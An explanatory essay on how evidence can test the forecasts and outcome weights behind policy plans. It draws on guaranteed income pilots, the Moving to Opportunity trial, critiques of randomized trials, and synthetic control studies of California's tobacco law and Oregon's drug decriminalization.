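# Whether value judgments and policy plans can be checked against evidence

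## The parts of a plan that evidence could check

A value judgment is a claim that something is good or bad, better or worse than something else, or something that somebody ought to do. A plan is a proposed course of action, together with a forecast of its effects and a judgment that those effects are worth having. Scientists test a hypothesis by working out what it predicts and then running an experiment. Moral philosophers have long asked whether anything could test a value judgment in a similar way. For plans, the question is also practical, because governments often adopt them and want to know which ones were mistakes.

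Guaranteed income programmes give poor families money with no conditions on how they use it. In *Right on Time* (2026), the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for these programmes, counts more than 250 American pilots over the past decade. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, spent $42 million on a pilot that paid 3,250 residents $500 a month for two years. Officials hoped it would improve economic mobility, financial stability and health, according to *Cook County Promise Pilot* (Leader-Smith, Schexnider and colleagues, 2025). The payments ended in January 2025. That November the county board voted $7.5 million for a permanent programme, and a year later it raised the sum to $12.5 million, according to *Cook County made history on guaranteed income* (2026), by two supporters, Tramil and Hobbs.

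In support of its guaranteed income programme, Cook County cites a survey in which 75 percent of participants felt more financially secure and 70 percent said the programme had helped their mental health. *Chicago's guaranteed income guarantees less opportunity* (2025), a hostile opinion piece from RealClearWire, objects that the published benefits came with no results from a control group, and warns that such programmes threaten public finances. Any overall verdict on the programme, for or against, depends on a forecast of what the payments will do and a set of outcome weights, which specify how much one unit of each outcome counts. Evidence bears on the forecast and on the weights in very different ways.

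### The forecast

A forecast of a policy's effects is a claim about how outcomes will differ from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. That difference is called the treatment effect. CBS News reported that in a pilot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, employment among people who received payments rose from 36 to 40 percent in a year, a gain of four points. In a control group that received no money, employment fell from 30 to 28 percent. If recipients' employment would also have fallen two points without the payments, the payments made a difference of six points. That assumption may not hold, because the two groups' employment rates were already six points apart at the start.

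*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. They can then separate deadweight (what would have happened anyway) from additionality (what the intervention brings about). Some of the positive results in Cook County's survey may be deadweight. Cook County also announced that 45 percent of participants had avoided debt because of the programme, but to answer a question like that, participants have to estimate for themselves what would have happened without it.

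A larger trial gives some reason to wait for the comparison before relying on the impression from the survey. The OpenResearch Unconditional Cash Study paid 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. Total debt rose among those on the larger sum, mostly through car loans and bank loans, according to the Inclusive Economy Lab's *Policymakers' Report* (2025), which University of Chicago researchers wrote for the county's commissioners. The $1,000 payments were twice as large as Cook County's and went to different people, so the result does not refute the survey.

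Cook County can make that comparison because a lottery divided 12,488 eligible applicants into 3,250 who got the money and 9,238 who did not. As of October 2025, Leader-Smith and colleagues had described the applicants but had not yet reported any effects of the money.

Ground truth is a right answer known independently of the judgment being checked. Forecasts come close to having one, because payroll and credit records do not depend on what anybody predicted. They fall short because a treatment effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and researchers have to estimate the latter.

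### The weights

Two commissioners could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether a plan is good. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients saved somewhat more. They felt more financially secure in the first year, but the feeling had faded by the third. They were also about four percent less likely to be employed and worked an hour or two less each week. A commissioner who cares mostly about earnings will call that a poor result. Another may be glad that the parent of a small child can work less, and the Inclusive Economy Lab lists caretaking, study and leisure among the things recipients may have done with the time. Measuring the hours more precisely would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether an hour less of paid work is a loss at all.

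A weighted sum keeps the two kinds of claim apart:

V = w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + wₙτₙ = Σ wᵢτᵢ

Here τᵢ is the plan's treatment effect on outcome i, wᵢ is the weight on that outcome, and V is the overall verdict. Only the ratios between weights matter for ranking plans, since doubling every weight doubles every V without changing the order. An outcome missing from the list effectively has a weight of zero.

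Now imagine a city that can afford either monthly cash or a job-training scheme, at the same cost. The figures are invented.

| | Cash | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra households per 100 able to meet an emergency bill | +10 | +3 |
| Extra adults per 100 in work | −2 | +4 |
| V if both outcomes have a weight of 1 | 8 | 7 |
| V if the weight on work rises to 2 | 6 | 11 |

Cash wins under equal weights. With the same forecasts, training wins easily if a job counts for twice as much as the ability to meet an emergency bill. The plans tie when 10 − 2w = 3 + 4w, which puts the weight on work, w, at 7/6, or about 1.17. The UK government calls the point at which a changed assumption stops an option being value for money a "switching value", and requires officials to calculate such values for their preferred option. The requirement is mainly meant for assumptions such as costs, but the technique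 works just as well for weights.

A changed forecast can also reverse the ranking. If both weights stay at 1 but cash reduces employment by four adults per 100 instead of two, V for cash falls to 6 and training ranks first again. When two people disagree about a plan, it helps to find out which part they disagree about, because a better study could settle a disagreement about the forecast but might not settle one about the weights. The Jain Family Institute's *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* describes three headlines about a single cash study, which supporters took as proof of an urgently needed tool against poverty and detractors took as proof of waste. Both groups had the same estimates. Some people may have misread them, but different weights would be enough to produce the disagreement.

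A verdict on a plan also depends on how the plan compares with the alternatives. In September 2026, Sacramento announced payments of $900 a month for young people who had left foster care, and its mayor said the city was putting the money where it could have "the greatest impact", as Sacramento City Express reported in *New Sacramento program offers eligible foster youth $900 a month* (2026). Checking that claim would require a V for the other things the fund could have paid for.

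The same point defeats one popular argument for guaranteed income, that the payments help the local economy. The Inclusive Economy Lab had consultants model how spending from Cook County's payments spread through local businesses, and RealClearWire reports the result as $5.4 million a year in extra output. The UK government tells officials to leave such effects out when they compare options, on the ground that almost any public spending produces them. A benefit that every option shares adds the same amount to every V, so it doesn't help officials choose between them.

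Governments do sometimes write their weights down. In British appraisal a cash payment from one household to another is a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so it cancels out. Cook County's 24 payments of $500 to 3,250 people come to $39 million, and on this accounting nearly all of the programme's budget would count as neither gain nor loss until somebody looked at its further effects. But British officials may also apply a welfare weight:

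welfare weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46. If £500 moves to such a household from one on the median, the net gain to society is zero without the weights and about £730 with them.

The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as their incomes rise. The weight therefore rests partly on evidence, but it also assumes that one household's welfare matters as much as another's, which income surveys can't show. Without that assumption, the fact that an extra pound does more for a poor household doesn't imply that the government should count that pound for more. The UK government requires officials to show the weighted and unweighted figures side by side, so ministers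 can at least see how much difference the weighting makes.

### Instrumental and final value

Some weights are easier to check than others. A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Money is the standard example of instrumental value. Freedom from constant worry plausibly has final value.

Facts bear directly on instrumental value. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004) argues that if a theory may assume that x is valuable, then finding that y causes x supports the judgment that y is instrumentally valuable. Evidence can also weaken such a judgment. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' financial assets rose by about $1,000, but their debts also rose and their net worth did not change. This gives anyone who valued savings as a means to wealth a reason to value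 them less for that purpose.

The distinction also guards against counting the same good twice, as happens when savings matter only because they reduce worry, but savings and worry each get a weight in the sum. Following the chain of reasons (cash pays the bills, and paid bills mean less worry) eventually leads to something a person values for no further reason, and its value can't be inferred from what it causes.

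### What the sum leaves out

A scheme that forced recipients into assigned jobs might do well on both rows of the table above. One could add freedom to the list and give it a weight, but then a large enough gain in employment would outweigh the coercion, and many people think gains elsewhere cannot justify violating a right. In British practice, legal requirements and ethical standards may act as constraints on a proposal, and an option that fails them never reaches the detailed comparison of costs and benefits.

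V also leaves out the fairness of the procedure. Cook County received more than 233,000 applications for its 3,250 places and drew lots. If officials had given the places to acquaintances with the same needs, the treatment effects and V could have been identical. Outcome measures also can't capture one of the county's defences of its programme. On Cook County's *About the Promise Pilot Program* page, the board president, Toni Preckwinkle, says that the county respects all its residents, whatever the size of their bank accounts. That reason concerns how a government should treat people, and it could still hold if the trial's results were disappointing.

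A check can miss outcomes that nobody listed. The OpenResearch trial found that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the payments. Household earnings fell by about $3,300, because other adults in the home also worked less. A study that followed only the recipients would have missed nearly half of the loss. Averages can also hide effects. In Compton, California, another cash trial found no overall effect on how financially secure people felt, but women reported an improvement and men a decline. The sum can reflect this difference if somebody enters the two groups separately.

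The UK government does not judge a proposal by a single figure. A proposal whose measured benefits fall short of its costs may still be worth the money if it has important benefits that nobody can price.

### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality moved without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He observed that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer should explain how it could follow from statements that do not contain it. For example, "monthly payments reduce distress" does not entail "the county ought to make monthly payments". The argument becomes valid with an added premise, such as "the county ought to do whatever reduces distress at this price", but that premise is itself an "ought" statement. In the weighted sum, the weights express such premises.

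Hume also held that the wrongness of an act lies in the disapproval an observer feels, not in the act itself. One can accept the gap between "is" and "ought" without accepting this view of wrongness.

Philosophers disagree about how much the gap between facts and value judgments matters. Anderson grants that no value judgment follows deductively from facts, but replies that no scientific theory follows deductively from its evidence either, since theories always go beyond the observations that support them. Anderson thinks the question is whether facts can count as evidence for a value judgment, and argues that they can, with emotional experience as one source of evidence. The rival position, which Anderson calls instrumentalism, is that people can use reason to find the means to their ends but not to evaluate the ends themselves. The comparison with science removes one argument for instrumentalism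 but does not establish the opposite view, because scientists broadly agree that a failed prediction counts against a theory, while philosophers have no comparable agreement about what would count against a final value.

The problem now also arises with AI systems, which propose plans and give moral advice. The people who oversee these systems need to judge the answers by more than how persuasive they sound.

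Several sources of feedback are on offer, and they bear on different parts of a plan:

- Policy trials estimate treatment effects, and so test the forecast.
- Natural experiments, in which events happen to expose some people or places to a policy and spare others, do the same for decisions that nobody could randomize.
- Scored forecasts, which compare predictions with later results, bear on how far to trust whoever made the forecast.
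- Reported wellbeing, meaning people's ratings of their own lives, could supply a common unit for the weights.
- Lived experience may bear on final values, when people get what they wanted and find out what it is like.
- Moral intuitions, which are judgments that seem right without being inferred from another belief, bear on the weights and also on the rights and procedures that the sum omits.
- Reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments, principles and background beliefs until they fit together, bears on whether the weights and the verdict cohere with the rest of what that person thinks.
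- Experiments in living, an idea of John Stuart Mill's, bear on the conception of a good life from which the weights come.

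## Randomized trials of policies

A randomized trial estimates a policy's treatment effect by assigning the policy at random. Researchers start with a list of eligible people, who have usually applied or agreed to take part. A lottery like Cook County's splits the list into a treatment group, which gets the policy, and a control group. Months or years later, the researchers measure the same outcome in both groups. They use the control group's average as an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the treatment group's average would have been without the policy, and subtract it from the treatment group's actual average.

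Each person i has two possible outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the policy and Yᵢ(0) without it. The gap between them is that person's treatment effect. Nobody can observe it, because nobody both gets the policy and goes without it. For the N people in a trial, the average treatment effect (ATE) is

ATE = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

An average of differences equals the difference between the averages, so researchers can estimate the ATE without knowing the effect on any individual:

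estimate = treatment group's mean outcome − control group's mean outcome

Take an invented job-training scheme with four applicants and two places.

| Applicant | Weekly earnings without training | Weekly earnings with training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $140 | +$40 |
| Ben | $200 | $220 | +$20 |
| Carla | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Dev | $400 | $420 | +$20 |

The true ATE is $20. If Ana and Ben win the lottery, they average $180 while Carla and Dev average $350, so the estimate is −$170. If Carla and Dev win, the estimate is +$210. The other four possible draws give −$80, +$10, +$30 and +$120. The six estimates average out to the true ATE, which is what statisticians mean when they call the method unbiased, but any single estimate can still be badly wrong.

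Larger trials tend to miss by less. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the treatment and control groups, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcome within each group. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and annual earnings have a standard deviation of $8,000. The standard error is then about $358. If the treatment group earns $900 more on average, the usual 95 percent interval (about two standard errors either side) runs from roughly $200 to $1,600. The training probably raised earnings, but the estimate of how much is imprecise. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people.

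Some people in the treatment group will turn the policy down. People who accept may differ from people who don't, so comparing only those who accepted with the control group would lose the benefit of the lottery. Researchers therefore compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not, which gives the effect of the offer. If the average effect of offering training was $900, half the treatment group accepted, and the offer did nothing for the rest, then the average effect of taking up the training was $900 ÷ 0.5 = $1,800. A government that cannot force anyone to accept needs the $900 figure for its budget, while an applicant deciding whether to accept would want the $1,800 figure.

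### Moving to Opportunity

People in poor neighbourhoods earn less and have worse health than people elsewhere, but families partly choose where they live, so the neighbourhood may not be the cause. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a trial, Moving to Opportunity, to test whether it is. The trial enrolled 4,604 families with children between 1994 and 1998. They lived in public or subsidized housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, in areas where at least 40 percent of residents were poor. About three-quarters of the applicants said that getting away from gangs and drugs was a main reason they applied.

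A lottery put the families into three groups. One group received counselling about where to move and a rent voucher that, for the first year, was valid only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 percent. Another received an ordinary voucher. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing. Of the families offered the restricted voucher, 48 percent used it to move. A year after the lottery, those who had moved were living in areas with a poverty rate about 35 percentage points below the control group's 50 percent.

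Four to seven years after the lottery, researchers found a large fall in arrests for violent crime among young people whose families had been offered vouchers. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) reports no sign of this fall at 10 to 15 years. The vouchers had not made adults more economically self-sufficient, nor had they improved children's maths and reading scores, even among those who were below school age when their families entered the lottery.

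The same adults were healthier in some respects. Moving with the restricted voucher cut the share with extreme obesity by 7 percentage points, from 18 percent in the control group, and roughly halved the rate of diabetes. A broader index of physical health also improved, but by too little to rule out chance. The adults were also more satisfied with their lives. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that a 13-point drop in neighbourhood poverty raised wellbeing by about as much as the difference in wellbeing between households whose annual incomes are $13,000 apart. The average control family's income was about $20,000.

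The effects on children's earnings took longer to appear. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax records through 2012. Among children under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of a restricted voucher raised annual earnings in their mid-twenties by $1,624 (standard error $662). Moving with the voucher raised them by $3,477, or 31 percent of the control group's average. Children who were 13 to 18 at the lottery earned $967 a year less if their families had received the offer, a difference that could be due to chance. Adults still showed no gain in earnings.

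A researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find a "significant" effect by chance, and several teams had already analysed these data. But Chetty and colleagues had good reason to expect larger gains for younger children before they went back to the trial, because they had seen that pattern in a separate study of more than five million families who moved. They also ran a test that allowed for the subgroups in earlier work. If the vouchers had done nothing for the younger children, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance of results this strong. The size of the gain remains uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the effect of the offer runs from about $330 to $2,900. The reason for the gain is also uncertain, because children who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighbourhood. The trial cannot separate the benefit of those extra years from the possibility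 that moving is less disruptive for a small child.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary calling the new findings the experiment's "vindication". The findings came from the same lottery and the same families as before. When Chetty and colleagues used only the data up to 2008 and did not split the children by age, they found no effect on the children's economic outcomes. An official who cared only about adults' earnings would have judged the vouchers a failure at every stage, while one who cared mainly about wellbeing could have called them a success years before the findings on children's earnings.

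A successor trial in Washington State has the same timing problem. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) found that information, some money and help with the housing search raised the share of voucher holders who moved to areas with good prospects for children from 15 to 53 percent. Miller and Verma (2026) have registered a follow-up of up to seven years that will measure parents' earnings and children's school performance. In Moving to Opportunity, a follow-up of that length would have ended too early to detect the younger children's higher earnings, and test scores did not predict them.

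### What a lottery does not provide

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think that the public, and some researchers, trust trials too much. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, do not object to running them. They object to treating the result as the truth because a lottery produced it. One of their targets is a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which told readers that a randomized comparison removes every other factor that might explain the difference between the groups. In any actual trial,

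difference in means = average effect on the treated + (S₁ − S₀)

where S₁ and S₀ are the average contributions of all other causes to the outcome in the treatment and control groups. Randomization makes S₁ − S₀ zero on average over many imaginary repetitions, but a government normally runs the trial once. When Ana and Ben won the training places, the average effect on the two of them was $30. They would have earned $200 less than Carla and Dev anyway, and $30 − $200 gives the −$170.

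Researchers can limit the imbalance by sorting applicants into blocks, for instance by past earnings, and drawing lots within each block. But to choose the blocks, they need to know which causes matter, and trials were appealing partly because they were supposed to work without that knowledge.

A few extreme cases can also make the usual statistical tests unreliable. If most people gain little from a small business loan but a handful build large firms, the result of a trial depends heavily on which group the handful land in. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a policy whose true average effect was zero but which helped a few people enormously. The effect was statistically significant in 14 percent of trials with 25 people in each group and 6 percent of trials with 500, when the error rate should have been 5 percent.

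Even a precise estimate is only an average for the people in the trial. It can hide gains for some and losses for others, as in the Compton cash trial, and researchers cannot tell from the data how many people a policy harmed without making further assumptions. Deaton and Cartwright imagine two similar schools in a trial of a new teaching method, which works on average but fails at one of them. They suggest that the other school might learn more from visiting that school and finding out why the method failed than from the average result.

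Applying a trial's result somewhere else requires knowledge that the trial did not produce. A policy works only if certain other conditions, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors, are in place. For example, paying parents to send their children to school will raise attendance only if a school with teachers is within reach and the parents do not strongly object to schooling. These conditions hold in many countries, so such payments usually work, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. The 29 estimates that Deaton and Cartwright cite range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and 25 of them are positive.

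What would happen without a programme also varies from place to place. One programme gave very poor families livestock, training and other support, and researchers found largely positive effects in five of the six countries where they tested it. The exception was Honduras, where the programme's chickens died. A trial of a similar scheme in South India did not reproduce the gains, because families in the control group could get much the same help from other sources.

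Other kinds of study can fill some of the gaps that randomized trials leave. The families in Moving to Opportunity had volunteered, and children whose parents volunteer to move may benefit more from moving than other children would. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, studied children whose families had to leave public housing because the authorities were demolishing it, and found that they benefited too.

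### The case for trials

Defenders of trials can accept most of this. The standard error already allows for unlucky draws, which is why it is so large in small trials. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) makes the related point that bias is a property of a procedure, so a chance imbalance can make one result wrong without making the study biased. Deaton and Cartwright agree about the statistics, and their objection here is mostly to how people describe trials. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, even calls it astounding that a trial can estimate the average of quantities nobody can measure individually.

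The defenders' better argument is that other methods often do worse. *Evaluating Contradictory Experimental and Non-Experimental Estimates of Neighborhood Effects on Economic Outcomes* (Harding, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the adults in Moving to Opportunity without using the lottery, as a researcher with ordinary survey data would have to. The results closely resembled those from a long-running national survey, in which people in better neighbourhoods do better economically. Using the lottery to study the same adults had shown no such benefit. A natural explanation is that people who end up in better neighbourhoods differ from others in ways that surveys miss.

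Home energy reports show households how their electricity use compares with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott found that the first ten sites to test reports from one company, Opower, had unusually many residents who cared about conservation, so the early trials overstated the reports' effect elsewhere. But according to a World Bank blog post on this work, estimates made without randomization were far more misleading than those from the first ten sites.

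Lotteries also help when people distrust whoever is running the study. Austin Bradford Hill used one in the British trial of streptomycin partly to stop doctors from choosing which patients got the drug. Deaton and Cartwright concede that a trial is valuable when an opponent does not share the researcher's assumptions. They add that a study of a whole population's administrative records can be better than a small trial on unrepresentative volunteers, which is surely true for some questions. The defenders of randomized trials still seem to me to have the stronger case, on this evidence, for the narrower question of whether a policy made a difference to the people who received it.

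### How far results travel

The economist Eva Vivalt collected the results of many evaluations of development programmes, such as cash transfers, so that evaluations of the same kind of programme could be compared. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* describes the collection. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that effects varied widely within the collection. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. Accounting for each study's characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation, so a forecaster who knows who will run a programme, and where, can do better than one who predicts the average.

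In parallel trials in Kenya, a programme had a smaller effect when the government ran it than when a charity did, according to Deaton and Cartwright. A ministry that adopts a charity's successful programme should therefore expect a smaller effect when its own staff run it.

Published results can also mislead because journals publish only some trials. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded reminder letter, that leaves people's options open. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test such changes for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

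Both sets of trials used lotteries, so a lack of randomization cannot explain the gap. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of it to selective publication, which small samples make worse. In the training example, the standard error is $358, so an estimate has to exceed about $700 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were $300 and journals published only significant gains, every published estimate would be more than twice the true effect.

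Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) noted that some nudges reached people in person and others by letter, probably because of the constraints on government agencies. An effect of 1.4 points may still justify a cheap letter, but it would be much smaller than planned for an official who expected 8.7.

### Plans that nobody can randomize

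Some trials are possible but hard to defend. In the 1970s doctors developed a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs, and in early use deaths fell from 80 to 20 percent. The inventors then ran a trial in which each success raised the chance that the next baby would get the same treatment. Eleven babies were treated with the machine and lived, and the one who received conventional care died. Other doctors still wanted a standard trial. When it was run, four of the ten babies in the control group died, while all nine on the machine lived. Deaton and Cartwright use the case to argue that ignoring good prior evidence can be unethical.

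Other policies have different effects when everyone adopts them. Suppose a trial shows that a new way of using fertilizer raises a few hundred farmers' cocoa harvests by 20 percent. The world price does not change, so their revenue also rises by 20 percent. If every cocoa farmer adopted the method and the larger harvest cut the price by 30 percent, each farmer's revenue would be 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of its original level, a fall of 16 percent. These figures are invented, but Deaton and Cartwright also use cocoa to make the point that a policy can help everyone in a trial and hurt the same people at full scale.

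A simple comparison of means assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. School vouchers may violate that assumption, since a voucher might help one child while vouchers for all could worsen the schools that the remaining children attend. Vaccines violate it too, because widespread vaccination also protects unvaccinated people. Researchers can sometimes address the problem by randomizing whole towns, or by varying the share of people in each town who get the policy, but these methods do not help when the policy affects a price set on a world market.

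A temporary trial may also be a poor guide to a permanent policy. In the American negative income tax experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, people who faced a high tax rate for a few years had a reason to take time off and make up the earnings later, which they would not have had under a permanent tax. The same concern applies to any guaranteed-income pilot with an end date.

A constitution usually has no control group, because a country adopts it for everyone at once. Even if several countries agreed to draw lots, the sample would be very small, and if only one country were treated, nobody could calculate a standard error, because a single outcome has no variance to measure. Wars are even harder to test this way, because no government would let a lottery decide whether it fights, and the result also depends on the enemy's plans. Past wars are a biased sample too, since governments presumably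 prefer to start wars they expect to win.

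## Natural experiments and synthetic control for decisions taken once

When a law covers a whole state, nobody there can serve as a control group, but researchers can treat the law as a natural experiment and compare the state with others that did not adopt it. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants in the two states. New Jersey did not adopt its policy at random, though, so researchers have to consider whether other differences between the states affected employment.

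### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences deals with lasting differences between places by comparing changes instead of levels:

estimate = (treated place after − treated place before) − (comparison place after − comparison place before)

If New Jersey's restaurants always employ more people than Pennsylvania's, the subtraction removes that gap. The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places without the policy. Researchers can check whether the outcome moved together in the two places before the policy, but not whether it would have continued to do so without it.

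California's cigarette sales fail even the first check. In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, funded anti-smoking campaigns and prompted many towns to restrict indoor smoking. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) reports sales for the years before the law in California and in 38 states that took no comparable measures by 2000.

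| Packs sold per person | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 127.1 | 120.2 | 90.1 |
| Average of 38 other states | 132.8 | 136.6 | 114.2 |
| Gap | 5.7 | 16.4 | 24.1 |

Suppose a researcher wrongly believed that California had passed its law in 1980. Difference-in-differences would give (90.1 − 120.2) − (114.2 − 136.6) = −7.7, and the researcher would conclude that a law that didn't yet exist had cut sales by almost eight packs a person.

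In the ten years after the real law, California's sales went from 22.5 packs below the national average to 40.4 packs below it. The same method would put the law's effect at 17.9 packs. Some of that widening would probably have happened without the law, which inflates the estimate. But Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida started tobacco programmes of their own in the 1990s, which lowered the national average and so reduces the estimate. The calculation doesn't show which error is bigger.

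### Building a synthetic California

Abadie and colleagues compared California with a mix of other states, weighted to resemble California before the law. The procedure, called synthetic control, has five steps.

1. Choose a donor pool of places that did not adopt the policy. Abadie and colleagues began with the other 49 states. They dropped the four with their own tobacco programmes and seven more that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, which left 38.
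2. Choose predictors of the outcome, measured before the policy. For California these were the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988.
3. Find the donor weights wⱼ that make the mix as similar as possible to the treated place. No weight may be negative, and together they must sum to one. Subject to those rules, a computer minimizes Σₘ vₘ(X₁ₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)², where X₁ₘ is the treated place's value on predictor m, Xⱼₘ is donor j's value, and vₘ is the importance of that predictor.
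4. Set the importance of each predictor so that the resulting mix tracks the outcome as closely as possible over the years before the policy.
5. Keep the donor weights fixed after the policy starts, and subtract. The estimated effect in year t is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, the treated place's actual outcome minus the mix's.

(Donor weights have nothing to do with the outcome weights in a verdict on a plan.)

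The best mix for California was 33.4 percent Utah, 23.4 percent Nevada, 19.9 percent Montana, 16.4 percent Colorado and 6.9 percent Connecticut, with zero weight on the other 33 states. Cigarette sales in this synthetic California were 127.0 packs per person in 1975, 120.4 in 1980 and 91.6 in 1988, close to the real figures in all three years. Income was about a quarter higher in the real California. The fourth step had given income almost no importance, because it added little to the prediction of cigarette sales once the other predictors were included.

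The rules about weights prevent the researcher from extrapolating. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the donors, so if a place is too unusual for any mix to match, the poor fit is visible. New Hampshire had the highest sales in the pool every year before 1989, and no combination of other states came close to matching it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method in such cases.

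A simple model shows why a good match over many years is worth having. Suppose the outcome in state i and year t, without the policy, is

δₜ + θₜZᵢ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ is whatever affects every state equally in year t, Zᵢ is the state's measured characteristics, θₜ is their influence, and εᵢₜ is noise. The remaining term multiplies an unmeasured trait, μᵢ, such as how much residents care about their health, by that trait's influence in year t, λₜ. Difference-in-differences works if λₜ stays constant, because subtraction then cancels the term. If concern about health begins to matter more in the 1980s, the term no longer cancels. But a mix of states that has followed California closely through years in which λₜ rose and fell probably has about the same μ as California, so it should keep following California when λₜ changes again. This reasoning requires fairly little noise and a long run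 of years before the policy, of which Abadie and colleagues had 19.

Cigarette sales in California fell below those in the synthetic California soon after the law took effect. Between 1989 and 2000 they were lower by an average of almost 20 packs per person a year, or about 25 percent, and by 2000 the difference had reached 26 packs. An earlier regression study, which compared California with the rest of the country, estimated the 1997 effect at about 14 packs. Abadie and colleagues estimate 24 packs for that year and attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's inclusion of states that had copied California.

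The method also assumes that the law did not affect the donor states. If anti-smoking feeling spread from California to Nevada, or tobacco companies moved advertising money from Utah to California, sales in the mix would have fallen too, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. Smuggling would make the estimate too large, because untaxed cigarettes do not appear in the sales figures. Abadie and colleagues think smuggling would have had to be massive to explain a gap of this size. The estimate covers the tax, the campaigns and the indoor smoking rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

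### The placebo test

An ordinary standard error is of little use here because the sales figures cover every pack taxed in the state, so there is no sampling error to measure. The uncertainty is over whether the mix of donor states shows what would have happened in California without its law. To test this, Abadie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on each of the 38 donor states, pretending each time that it had passed a tobacco law in 1988. None had, so any "effect" in these runs measures the method's error.

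Some of the placebo states fitted badly even before the law, so a large gap after 1988 means little for them. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's average squared gap after the law by its average squared gap before it. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. Its typical gap was under two packs before the law (an average squared gap of about 3) and around twenty afterwards. If the law had done nothing and the state to receive it had been picked at random, the chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would be 1/39, or 0.026.

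California was not chosen by such a lottery. It adopted its law after a decade in which its smokers had been cutting down faster than other Americans. The figure of 0.026 measures only how unusual the state's later path was, not the probability that Proposition 99 failed.

Statisticians still test new versions of the method on the California data. *Synthetic Control* (2026) gives a way to compute the weights exactly, whereas the usual software approximates them, and reports an effect almost identical to the original. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) warns that a mix of a few states may be unstable. It tries other rules that spread the weight over many more states, and every rule still shows a fall in sales. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) proposes a modified placebo test. In simulations based on the California data, it detected effects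 more often than the exact version of the standard test and gave fewer false alarms. These findings make the tobacco result more secure, but they are weaker support for synthetic control in general, because California is an easy case that every method in the 2025 paper could match well.

### Oregon's Measure 110

In November 2020 Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which on 1 February 2021 made Oregon the first American state to decriminalize possession of small amounts of all drugs. Possession became a violation with a $100 fine, which people could avoid by completing a health assessment. The measure also directed hundreds of millions of dollars in cannabis tax to treatment and related services. Supporters hoped that people who no longer feared arrest would call for help during an overdose, but overdose deaths rose by about half in 2021.

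Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, built a synthetic Oregon from monthly death rates in other states. From February to December 2021, 977 people died of unintentional overdoses in the real Oregon and 796 in the synthetic one, a difference of 181 deaths, or 23 percent (182 deaths in the 2023 journal version). Oregon ranked first of 50 in the placebo test, which gives a p-value of 0.02. Leaving out one donor state at a time gave estimates between 124 and 210 deaths, and assigning the law a false start date of August 2019 produced only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

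In September 2023 Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose*, used the same method and found no significant change. They followed Oregon for 14 months instead of 11 and counted suicides, homicides and deaths of unknown intent as well as accidents. Twelve other states did at least as badly as Oregon relative to their own synthetic versions, so the placebo result, including Oregon, was 13/50, or 0.26.

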